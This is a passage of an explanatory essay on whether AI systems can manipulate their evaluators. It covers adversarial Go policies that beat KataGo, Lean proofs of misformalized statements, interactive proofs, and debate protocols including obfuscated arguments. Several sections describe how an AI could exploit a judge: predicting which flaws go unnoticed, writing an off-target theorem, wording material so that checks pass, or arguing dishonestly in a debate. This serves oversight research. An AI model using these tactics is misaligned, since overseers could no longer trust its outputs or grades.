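A learner can limit her losses by meeting a stricter standard than low regret, called low *swap regret*. She meets it if she couldn't have done much better by replacing every use of one action with some other action. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis report that an optimizer facing such a learner gains almost nothing more by steering her than by committing to one set of probabilities from the start. An efficient method for exploiting her is known, but as with the method for zero-sum games, the optimizer gains little extra by using it.

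### Beating a superhuman Go program

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) trained programs called *adversaries* solely to beat it. Each adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could make only legal moves. It could query KataGo's neural network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

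The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without lookahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. Training the adversary took 20 days on one V100 graphics chip, or 0.13 percent of the computation that went into KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo patched with a simple rule against early passing.

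Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched version. This adversary lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the best human level. With ten million steps per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they haven't learned to play Go well.

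If beating KataGo by playing better Go counts as honest success, these experiments allow a rough comparison of *M* with *H*, the effort of succeeding honestly. Training the second adversary took about 2,200 chip-days, and training KataGo took about 15,900. A player as strong as KataGo would win only half its games against it, so an honest player would need to be much stronger to win 97 percent. On these figures, manipulation took at most a seventh of the computation. But KataGo's training is only a stand-in for *H*, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more efficient method might produce a stronger player with much less computation. The adversary also had to query KataGo's network, and its 2,200 chip-days don't include the computation that produced that network.

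Once the trick was known, people could reuse it with almost no computation. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top KataGo bot more than 90 percent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the trick against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The adversary did less well against other programs, winning 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. The human player understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it, while the adversary still chose its moves as if its opponents would play like KataGo.

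KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary almost stopped winning, but after about 1,150 more chip-days of training it won 47 percent of its games against the defended program at 4,096 steps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program of professional strength on a different kind of neural network. New adversaries beat all of them:

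| Program attacked | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo, early-passing trick | None | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Original KataGo, ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | 14% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 81% | Under 5% |
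| KataGo after nine rounds, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |

The adversary in the third row used a different trick, getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. Most of the other new attacks were variations on the ring. To a person, the variations look nearly alike and are about equally easy to stop, but each defense worked mainly against the versions used in KataGo's training. The defenses did make some attacks harder. The program trained for nine rounds beat all the earlier adversaries in its series, and new ones had more trouble beating it when it searched deeply. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation. Tseng and colleagues' results don't rule that out, but after nine rounds an attack still took far less computation than the defense.

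### The game between an AI and its judge

The Go results are consistent with the hardness theorems. The theorems concern guaranteeing a nearly optimal plan in every game, including contrived ones, whereas a manipulator needs only one plan that works in the game at hand. In Go, a narrow win counts as much as a large one, so an adversary that wins 97 percent of its games is within three percentage points of the best possible win rate, even though nobody could compute an exact best reply to KataGo, since Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> positions. The limit on what an optimizer can win from a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game like Go did not apply to KataGo, because the frozen copy learned nothing from its losses.

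The game between an AI and its human judge is not zero-sum, because the AI is rewarded for a high grade, the judge wants an accurate one, and good work with a good grade suits both. In such games, the gains from steering a learner can keep growing with the number of rounds, and finding the best way to steer the learner may be intractable. But the evaluator may not learn at all during a single training run. If developers keep the same grading program or instructions throughout, the AI faces an opponent that repeats its mistakes, as the Go adversaries did.

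A judge who does learn also has less information than the learners in the theorems, who find out after every round what each action would have earned. A flaw in a research proposal, unlike a loss at Go, may go undiscovered for years. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example discovers only a third of the bad work that she trusts and counts the rest as good. Each bad piece then raises her score for trusting by a third of a point on average. The worker no longer has to submit any good work first, because she will trust him more and more even if everything he submits is bad. The score would fall only if she discovered more than half of the bad pieces, and an AI that could predict which flaws she would miss could prevent that.

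## Evaluators that check proofs

Predicting which flaws a judge will miss doesn't help an AI if the judge misses none. Computer scientists have designed evaluators that come close to this for certain kinds of claims. These evaluators have two guarantees. *Completeness* means that the evaluator accepts an honest party's true claim with high probability. *Soundness* means that the evaluator accepts a false claim with at most a small probability, whatever the other party does.

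Soundness is a much stronger property than a low false acceptance rate on ordinary work, because it also covers drafts written to exploit the evaluator's habits.

### Proofs that a computer checks in full

In 2013 the mathematician Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the argument eventually filled more than 500 pages. A *formal proof* spares referees that reading by breaking an argument into steps so basic that a program can check each one. The aim is to take "expertise and persuasion" out of the process. Helfgott's theorem has had a formal proof since November 2026.

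In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Lean's checker doesn't depend on that understanding, and a proof's clarity or elegance doesn't affect whether it passes.

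Unless the checker has a bug, it won't accept a proof of a false statement. Premise 2, that the evaluator would accept some bad outputs, is therefore false for the statement in the Lean file. A system that can't prove the statement can't pass, however well it predicts what mathematicians find convincing.

The weak point of proof checkers used to be completeness, because formal proofs took so much expert labor that people with correct proofs seldom wrote them. That has changed quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026 and could do it in 30 hours by November. The startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups.

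A system can still manipulate the statement being proved. Suppose it has to write Helfgott's theorem in Lean and then prove it. The correct version is that for every odd *n* above 5, there are three numbers that are all prime *and* add up to *n*. The system could instead write that there are three numbers that add up to *n* *if* they are all prime. The numbers 4, 4 and 4 satisfy this for every *n*, because they aren't prime. The proof takes one line instead of 500 pages, and Lean correctly accepts it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that such a mistake produces a theorem that is "true and off target", without any visible failure.

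OpenAI released results on 372 problems on October 6, and 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Four days later, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A Lean proof may also cover only part of what a paper claims. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six OpenAI papers on spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. That proof does not cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

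Still, the evaluator now only has to read the statement and its definitions, not the proof. If she writes them herself before the system starts, it can exploit only her own mistakes. A system could also add its conclusion to the file as an axiom, or skip a step with Lean's placeholder for missing proofs, but a simple program can detect both.

### Checking a claim with random questions

Many claims are about computations too long for the evaluator to repeat. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* tries to convince a *verifier* of a claim by answering questions that the verifier chooses partly at random.

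Suppose a print shop offers two extras, which cost $2 and $3, and charges another $4 if a customer takes both. The four possible orders cost $0, $2, $3 and $9, or $14 in total. As a formula, the price is 2*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*, where *x* and *y* are 1 for each extra the customer takes and 0 otherwise. The prover can convince the verifier that the total is 14 without her adding up the four prices:

1. He adds the prices with and without the second extra, leaving *x* open, and sends her the result, 8*x* + 3. She checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 3 and 11, add up to 14.
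2. She picks a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 for *x*, say 5. His formula gives 43 there. Nobody can order an extra five times over, but the price formula still has a value at *x* = 5.
3. He sends the price for *x* = 5 with *y* left open, which is 23*y* + 10. She checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 33, add up to 43.
4. She picks a random number for *y*, say 7. His formula gives 171. She puts 5 and 7 into the original price formula, also gets 171, and accepts.

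Now suppose he claims that the total is 15. He can't send 8*x* + 3, because its values add up to 14, so he has to send a false line, such as 9*x* + 3. Two different lines cross at most once, so there is at most one chance in 1,000 that her random number falls where his line meets the true one. Otherwise he has a new false claim to defend. At *x* = 5, for example, his line gives 48 instead of 43. He then has to send a second false line, which again has at most one chance in 1,000 of matching the true line at her random number. If it doesn't match, she catches him when she does her own calculation.

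His overall chance is at most 2 in 1,000. If she repeats the whole conversation with new random numbers, it falls to 4 in a million, and a third run brings it to 8 in a billion. More computation doesn't help him, because he has to send each line before he sees her number.

With 30 extras there are more than a billion possible orders, but the conversation takes only 30 rounds, and the verifier uses the price formula once. Lance Fortnow and three colleagues devised this method, the *sum-check protocol*, around 1990. Adi Shamir then used its ideas to show that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

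### Proofs with an efficient honest prover

Shamir's theorem puts no limit on the honest prover's computation. Proving an answer might take vastly more computation than finding it, and then an honest system with limited computation would fail along with the dishonest ones. A *doubly-efficient* interactive proof rules this out. If the task takes *T* steps, the honest prover needs a number of steps that is only polynomial in *T*, and the verifier needs far fewer than *T*. Soundness still holds against a cheater with unlimited computation.

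Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum constructed the first general proofs of this kind. The verifier's work depends mainly on the *depth* of the computation, which is the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. Adding a million numbers in pairs takes about a million additions but only 20 layers, because each layer halves the count of numbers left to add. The prover and verifier work back from the last layer to the first, using a version of the sum-check protocol at each layer.

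Later work covers deep computations too, if they use polynomial memory and don't run too long. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP=PSPACE* (2026) puts the current limit at *n*<sup>*O*(√(log *n*/log log *n*))</sup> steps for an input of length *n*, which is somewhat more than polynomial.

A *batch* proof lets an evaluator check many outputs with about as much work as checking one. Such proofs exist for some problems, but *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) cites evidence against having them for all of NP with an efficient honest prover. They would imply that all of NP also has proofs that hide which of several solutions the prover holds, even from an observer with unlimited computation, and researchers doubt that this is possible.

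With a doubly-efficient proof, the effort of honest success, *H*, is the effort of doing the task and proving it. Manipulation has no comparable effort *M*, because a cheater can only hope that the evaluator's questions happen not to expose his false claim. He can try again if the evaluator allows it. If a false claim passes half the time, he needs two attempts on average, but if it passes with probability 2<sup>−40</sup>, even a million attempts give him only about a one-in-a-million chance of success.

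### False proofs that are too hard to find

An *interactive argument* is like an interactive proof, except that it is sound only against provers with limited computation, a property called *computational soundness*. The verifier would accept some false proofs, so soundness depends on these provers being unable to find one.

Joe Kilian devised the standard example in 1992. The prover rewrites his proof in a very redundant form, in which a false claim leaves errors in a large share of the text. The verifier then needs to check only a few places, chosen at random. The rewritten proof is too long to send, but if the prover kept it and only answered the verifier's questions, he could invent each answer after hearing the question. He therefore has to commit to the whole text before she asks anything.

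He does this with a *hash tree*. He computes a short fingerprint of each entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one is left, which he sends to her. To reveal one entry out of a million, he sends the entry and the 20 fingerprints she needs to recompute the final fingerprint. He can change an entry afterward only if he finds two different texts with the same fingerprint, and many such pairs exist.

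For a million entries, an honest prover computes about two million fingerprints to build the tree, which takes a laptop about a second. With a well-designed 256-bit fingerprint, any published method needs about 2<sup>128</sup> tries, or 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, to find a matching pair. So the cheater's search is more than 10<sup>32</sup> times as long as the honest prover's work on the tree. Premise 2 is true here, because the evaluator would accept some false proofs, but premise 3, that these take less computation to find than good outputs, is false.

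That margin depends on an unproved assumption and on the length of the fingerprint, as it did with the company that stored a customer's file. An evaluator who expects a more powerful cheater can use longer fingerprints, which add little to the honest prover's work but multiply the cheater's work.

### When the computation depends on human judgment

The verifier in all these protocols can write down the exact computation she wants to check. Human judgment has no such description. In the print shop, the verifier had to evaluate the price formula at *x* = 5. A person can judge whether a contract is fair with or without a certain clause, but has no formula for fairness that could be evaluated with five times the clause.

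Theorists therefore treat the person as an oracle. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) look for single-prover protocols that work with such an oracle. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work efficiently for every computation. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a person would approve each of its 1,000 clauses, and an AI has slipped in one bad clause. A person who reads 20 clauses at random has a 2 percent chance of finding it.

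One way around this is to add a second AI that argues the opposite side. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two equally capable AIs, one of them truthful. They keep a single prover and instead assume either that the computation still works when some answers are wrong or that the oracle has a simple mathematical form.

A computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a share *ε* of the oracle's answers never changes the result. Suppose a ministry has 100,000 letters about a new law. A person could judge whether each letter opposes the law, and a long statistical program would turn those judgments into a yes-or-no answer about whether opposition is growing. The AI claims that the answer is yes, and the protocol has three steps:

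1. The AI judges all the letters, runs the program, and commits to the full list of questions and answers with a hash tree.
2. It uses Kilian's protocol to prove that it knows a list with that fingerprint, that the program really asks those questions, and that with those answers the program ends in yes.
3. The person picks 2/*ε* entries at random, has the AI reveal them, and judges those letters herself. If any answer is wrong, she rejects the claim.

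The second step stops the AI from replacing awkward questions with easy ones and answering those truthfully, so it can cheat only by giving false answers. If at most a share *ε* of the answers are false, they don't affect the result. If more are false, the chance that she picks none of them in her random checks is at most 1/*e*<sup>2</sup>, or about 14 percent. With an *ε* of 5 percent, she reads 40 letters, and she would still read 40 if there were ten million. Reading 270 would cut the chance of missing the cheating to about one in a million.

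Chen and colleagues also give protocols for robust computations that hold against cheaters with unlimited computing power, but these require more resources. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, except in the third row. *D* is the depth of the computation, *d* is the number of levels at which later questions depend on earlier answers, and *σ* is a number the verifier chooses.

| Condition | Cheater's computation | Chance that a false claim passes | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
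|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions independent of earlier answers | Unlimited | 2<sup>−*σ*</sup> | *σ*/*ε* | *D* |
| Robust, any questions | Unlimited | 2<sup>−*σ*</sup> | *σd*/*ε* | *dD* |
| Robust, any questions | Polynomial | At most 1/2 | 2/*ε* | A fixed number |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial | Negligible | 1 | 1 |

Against cheaters with unlimited computing power, the verifier's own computation also grows with the total number of questions multiplied by *ε*. In the ministry's case that is 5,000 instead of 100,000, a modest saving.

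The last row covers oracles whose answers follow a polynomial of low degree. Two different lines cross at most once, and likewise two different polynomials of degree *k* agree in at most *k* places. The AI commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier then picks a random point and asks the oracle a single question there. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2<sup>128</sup> possible points, a false set of answers has about a 3 in 10<sup>31</sup> chance of passing the check.

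### Tasks that might qualify

Any database can be put in low-degree form, so Chen and colleagues suggest that their protocol could check an AI's claims about a large dataset such as the web. But the value of that form at a random point generally depends on every entry, so someone the evaluator trusts would have to hold the whole database and calculate the value. An archive with a fixed copy of the web might manage this. A human judge can't provide such a value unless a simple enough mathematical model can stand in for her.

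Robustness suits tasks in which many small judgments each contribute a little, like the ministry's letters or the average quality of a long translation. If the result were just a majority or an average, the person could sample the letters without the AI's help. The protocol is more useful when a long computation follows the judgments, because she doesn't have to repeat that computation either. The claim also can't be too close to the threshold. If 51 percent of the letters oppose the law, changing 5 percent of the answers can reverse the majority.

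Chen and colleagues' main example, a legal contract, is harder to fit. They suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by taking the majority answer of several people. This protects against random mistakes, but a cheater can concentrate his false answers on a single clause. If three people judge each of 1,000 clauses, two false answers out of 3,000 are enough to get a bad clause approved. If 101 people judge each clause, it takes 51 out of 101,000, which is still only about one in 2,000. With a tolerance that low, the protocol would ask about 4,000 questions, four times as many as judging every clause once would take. Chen and colleagues leave open how to make redundancy precise.

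The protocol also assumes that the honest AI knows the oracle's answers. In practice it would have to predict them, because nobody will judge 100,000 letters. If it predicts the person's judgment correctly 98 percent of the time, she has a 55 percent chance of finding at least one error in 40 random answers and rejecting an honest claim. She could allow a few mismatches, but then she would need to read more letters to tell an honest AI from a dishonest one.

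Soundness here means only that the result matches what the person would have concluded by answering every question herself. If a letter or a clause is worded so that she misjudges it, the protocol treats her mistake as the correct answer. An AI that writes the material it is judged on could fill it with such passages, and every random check would confirm its answers.

The research proposal with a bad assumption in its appendix fails the robustness condition, as the contract does, because a single judgment decides whether it would work. Every protocol here also requires a written procedure for turning small judgments into a verdict on the whole, and the proposal has none. Chen and colleagues list how to check tasks that nobody knows how to do as an open problem.

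## Evaluators who hear two opposing AI debaters

A reader who skims the appendix might still catch the bad assumption if someone pointed to the line. In an AI debate, a second AI can point to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. Both debaters state an answer to a question, and they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the debater who gave more true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

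"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge likes Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing every advantage of both places. A debater who switches to another line loses.

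The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If *M* is the effort of manipulation and *R* is the effort an honest opponent needs to refute a bad output in front of the judge, the claim is that *R* < *M*. If the opponent can put in effort *R*, manipulation fails even when it takes less effort than honest work, because the judge no longer accepts the bad output.

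Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical and tested it on a small scale. Their judge was a neural network that recognized handwritten digits from a few pixels. An honest program and a lying one, with equal search budgets, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, which they couldn't fake. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. With six pixels chosen in a debate, the honest program won 88.9 percent of the time when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4 percent when the liar could win by getting the judge to name any wrong digit.

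### What unlimited debaters can prove

Suppose the question is how many primes there are up to 100. The answer is 25, but Alice says 26. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26. There are 15 primes up to 50 and 10 above it, so at least one of her numbers is wrong. If she says 15 and 11, Bob points to the upper half. She then has to split her 11 between 51–75 and 76–100, and Bob again points to a part where her count is wrong. After at most seven splits, she is making a false claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that her counts add up and whether that one number is prime.

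The same method works for any computation that fits in a limited memory. A computer with 100 bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>100</sup> states, so it finishes within about 10<sup>30</sup> steps or repeats itself forever. Alice claims a final result and states what was in memory halfway through. If the result is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. After about 100 halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

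*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than both. A judge working alone in polynomial time can solve problems in P, and if an AI supplies solutions to check, the judge can also solve problems in NP. Irving and colleagues show that with two debaters and a polynomial number of turns, a polynomial-time judge can correctly solve any problem in PSPACE, provided that both debaters play optimally. Single-prover proofs can solve the same problems but fail when some steps depend on human judgment, whereas in a debate a person can judge the last disputed step.

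But optimal play may take an enormous amount of computation. Bob has to know what was in memory at the midpoint to point to the wrong half, which can mean running half of the 10<sup>30</sup> steps himself. A debate over the number of primes up to 2<sup>200</sup> takes only about 200 rounds, but the best method Irving and colleagues knew of needs about 2<sup>100</sup> steps to find the true count. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so it can't show that refuting a lie takes less computation than telling one. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

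### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. The researchers found several dishonest tactics and wrote rules against them. For instance, some debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The remedy was *cross-examination*, which for AI debaters means questioning a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy has no access to what was said later, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

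They found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments that both debaters know are wrong somewhere, though neither can find the error.

Suppose the question is whether a certain 617-digit number is prime. It is the product of two secret primes of about 309 digits each. A quick calculation called the Miller-Rabin test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Bob runs the test and gives the right answer. Alice runs it too, but she says that the number is prime and argues as follows:

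1. If the number weren't prime, it would have a factor between 2 and its square root. She claims that there is none.
2. She splits this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims is false, and Bob has to choose which to attack.
3. She splits the half he chose, and they continue until only one candidate is left, after about 1,024 rounds. The judge divides the number by that candidate.

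Bob wins only if he chooses the right half every time, and by then he has found a factor. No published method can find one in a reasonable time for a well-chosen number of this size. If he guesses, his chance of winning is less than one in 10<sup>300</sup>. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, but she only has to split ranges in half, which takes almost no computation.

Here *H*, the effort of honest success, is small because the test gives the right answer quickly. *M* is also small, but *R* is so large that the honest debater loses. Irving and colleagues worried that one debater might be stronger than the other, and proposed training two copies of the same system so that they would be evenly matched. That doesn't help Bob, because his task is hard for Alice too. They also suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which should expose a flaw that Alice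 planted on purpose but can't expose a factor she hasn't found.

Bob could present the Miller-Rabin test as an argument, with a proof that it works. But Alice can reply just as he did, by saying that some step must be wrong although she can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through her in this case. Checking the proof is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in it is better evidence that there is none.

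The physics debates proved harder to judge. Two honest arguments had reached more than 20 and about 30 claims, and much of each was still unwritten. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a claim to rule for the honest side. The dishonest arguments looked much the same. A dishonest debater builds one by picking a relevant claim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the claim supports her answer, then defends the claim with another of the same kind, without ever needing to find out which claims are false.

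Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument too long to check in full only if a random check would probably expose any error in its conclusion. This requires that the conclusion be wrong only when the argument contains many flaws. In complexity terms, polynomial-time debaters can establish answers only to problems in *MA*, the class for which a randomized polynomial-time checker can verify a written proof from a single source. A second debater therefore doesn't extend the range of problems, but it can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read.

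### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) starts from a written procedure that would reach the answer in *T* steps, some of which require a person's judgment. One debater, Alice, carries out the procedure and writes down every step. The other, Bob, looks for a mistake and names one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the same work himself.

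They prove that the honest side wins using on the order of *T* log *T* steps, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. For a million-step procedure, that is about 20 million steps, ignoring a constant factor. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. In the contract with one bad clause among 1,000, Bob names that clause and the person reads only that one.

Alice's trick with the prime number fails here because she would have to write a line for each of about 10<sup>308</sup> possible factors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let her propose her own solution and argue for it, as long as she writes the argument out in full. Bob then needs time roughly proportional to the time it would take to check her whole argument, so she can make refuting it take longer only by making it longer.

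The drawback is that honest debaters also have to write everything out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful AI may work out things that can't be shown in any argument of manageable length that people could check. Barnes and Christiano saw the same problem with human experts, who can be justifiably 90 percent sure of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. The honest AI also has to predict the person's judgment accurately at every step.

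People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem allows each judgment to be partly random. If the probability of every judgment changes by a small amount *δ*, the probability of the final result must change by at most *Kδ*. The number of human judgments needed grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>. If the final result is an average of the judgments, *K* is 1. For the contract, *K* is about 1,000, because if a person's chance of approving each clause drops from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance that all 1,000 pass drops to 37 percent. *K*<sup>2</sup> is then a million, so asking about every clause would be quicker than using the protocol. Even when *K* is 1, the protocol's constants give a total of about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis might show that far fewer are enough.

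*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computation has a million gates, each combining two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's 20-bit number, its output and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. The paper combines this method with the earlier theorem to show that reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* is enough for any problem in PSPACE with an *n*-bit input.

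They put the figure for a million-bit input at around 20, however complex the problem is, which is the minimum for any question whose answer depends on the whole input. Their method needs 43 with a trillion gates. The judge reads very little in both cases, but the debaters again have unlimited computing power, so the result doesn't bear on *M* or *R*.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

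Bob lost the debate about the 617-digit number because the rules required him to say where the factor was. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that he only has to say how likely each claim is. Alice, the *prover*, splits a claim into *q* subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, assigns a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims. Alice then picks one subclaim to continue with and says whether his probability for it is too high or too low.

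Suppose she splits the range into ten parts and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows from the Miller-Rabin test that one does, so he gives each part a 90 percent chance of having no factor. She picks the fourth part and splits it into ten again. He now gives each piece a 99 percent chance, which fits his earlier estimate, because a 10 percent chance of a factor spread over ten pieces is 1 percent for each.

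Alice earns a reward only if she correctly predicts whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the reward is proportional to the size of his error. If she bets that his estimate of 99 percent is too low, she usually gains 0.01 and occasionally loses 0.99, so on average she gains nothing. She could profit if she knew where the factor was, but Bob may use Alice's abilities in his own calculation, so he could then find it too.

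The full protocol has *d* levels of splitting. Before the first level, Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the original question is yes, and Alice gets a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer. At each level, she can win more by spotting that his estimate for the current claim is inconsistent with his estimates for its subclaims. At the last level, the human judge decides. The stakes rise by a factor of *ρ* at each level, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late recovers everything she lost earlier. *ρ* measures how sensitive her argument is to errors.

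The main theorem has two parts:

- An honest prover who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable enough, expects to earn at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, whatever the estimator does.
- Against any prover, some estimator of limited size holds her average earnings to at most *a*/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + *η*, where *a* is the share of questions she answers correctly and *η* is a margin as small as the estimator's effort allows.

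Lying therefore lowers what she can expect to earn, even if her arguments are obfuscated.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the estimator's effort as comparable to the prover's. Up to a constant factor, the estimator needs *q*2<sup>3*q*</sup>*nd*<sup>2</sup>/*η*<sup>2</sup> operations for a question of *n* bits, and each operation may call on the prover. The term *q*2<sup>3*q*</sup> is 128 for two subclaims but about 10 billion for ten. To tell honest provers from liars, *η* also has to be smaller than 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, which increases the number of operations further. So "comparable" means that *R* is a polynomial multiple of *M* when *q* is fixed, and the multiple can be very large. This is still far better than having to factor the number, but it doesn't establish that *R* < *M*.

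The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one by repeatedly correcting its estimates against the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure, because the true answers aren't available. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the estimator may have to be tailored to the particular prover. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in the post *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In reply, Barnes praised the formalization but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

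### What stability requires

Alice, the honest prover, needs a stable argument because Bob can be the dishonest debater. If he slightly understates the probability of every subclaim, each error may be too small to earn Alice much reward, even though together the errors undermine her conclusion.

An argument is *ρ-stable* if making each subclaim wrong with probability at most *ε* makes the conclusion wrong with probability at most *ρε*. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 published studies support a drug, and 66 do. Overturning the majority would take 17 errors among those 66, so *ρ* is a little under 4. If her conclusion instead needs all 99 studies to be right, *ρ* is 99. Bob can then claim that exactly one study is wrong, with each equally likely to be the one. If all 99 are right, his probability for each study is off by only about 1 percent, but he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

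An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. The main theorem was wrong under that definition. The July 2026 version instead uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim by itself.

The difference matters when errors are correlated. Suppose Bob says there is a 4 percent chance that a random 17 of the 66 supportive studies are all wrong, and that otherwise none are. Each study then has about a 1 percent chance of being wrong, but the majority has a 4 percent chance of being overturned. If the errors were independent, the chance of overturning the majority would be less than one in 10<sup>18</sup>. In Bob's story, once a few studies turn out to be wrong, each of the others has about a one in four chance of being wrong too. A limit on changes in conditional probabilities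 would exclude such a large shift. The corrected condition limits changes in marginal probabilities instead, which allows Bob's story, so an argument must withstand it to count as stable. This stricter condition leaves fewer true arguments that are sure to win, but it doesn't make lying safer, because the guarantee against a dishonest prover never depended on stability.

### Checking the most sensitive claims

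*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces Bob's probabilities with a simpler task. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob first solves a linear program to find how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit *ρ*, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same linear program, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

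If Alice's claim is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/*ρ*. After *d* levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*<sup>*d*</sup>. He needs to know how her conclusion depends on her answers, but not which answers are false.

The table applies this to an example in which Alice claims that a majority of 99 studies support her. Her claim is false if at most 49 do. The table assumes that she tells as few lies as possible, and its last column also assumes three levels with the same proportions at each.

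| Studies she says support her | False answers among them | Chance of picking one | Debates per caught lie, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 770 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 59 |
| 90 | 41 | 46% | 11 |

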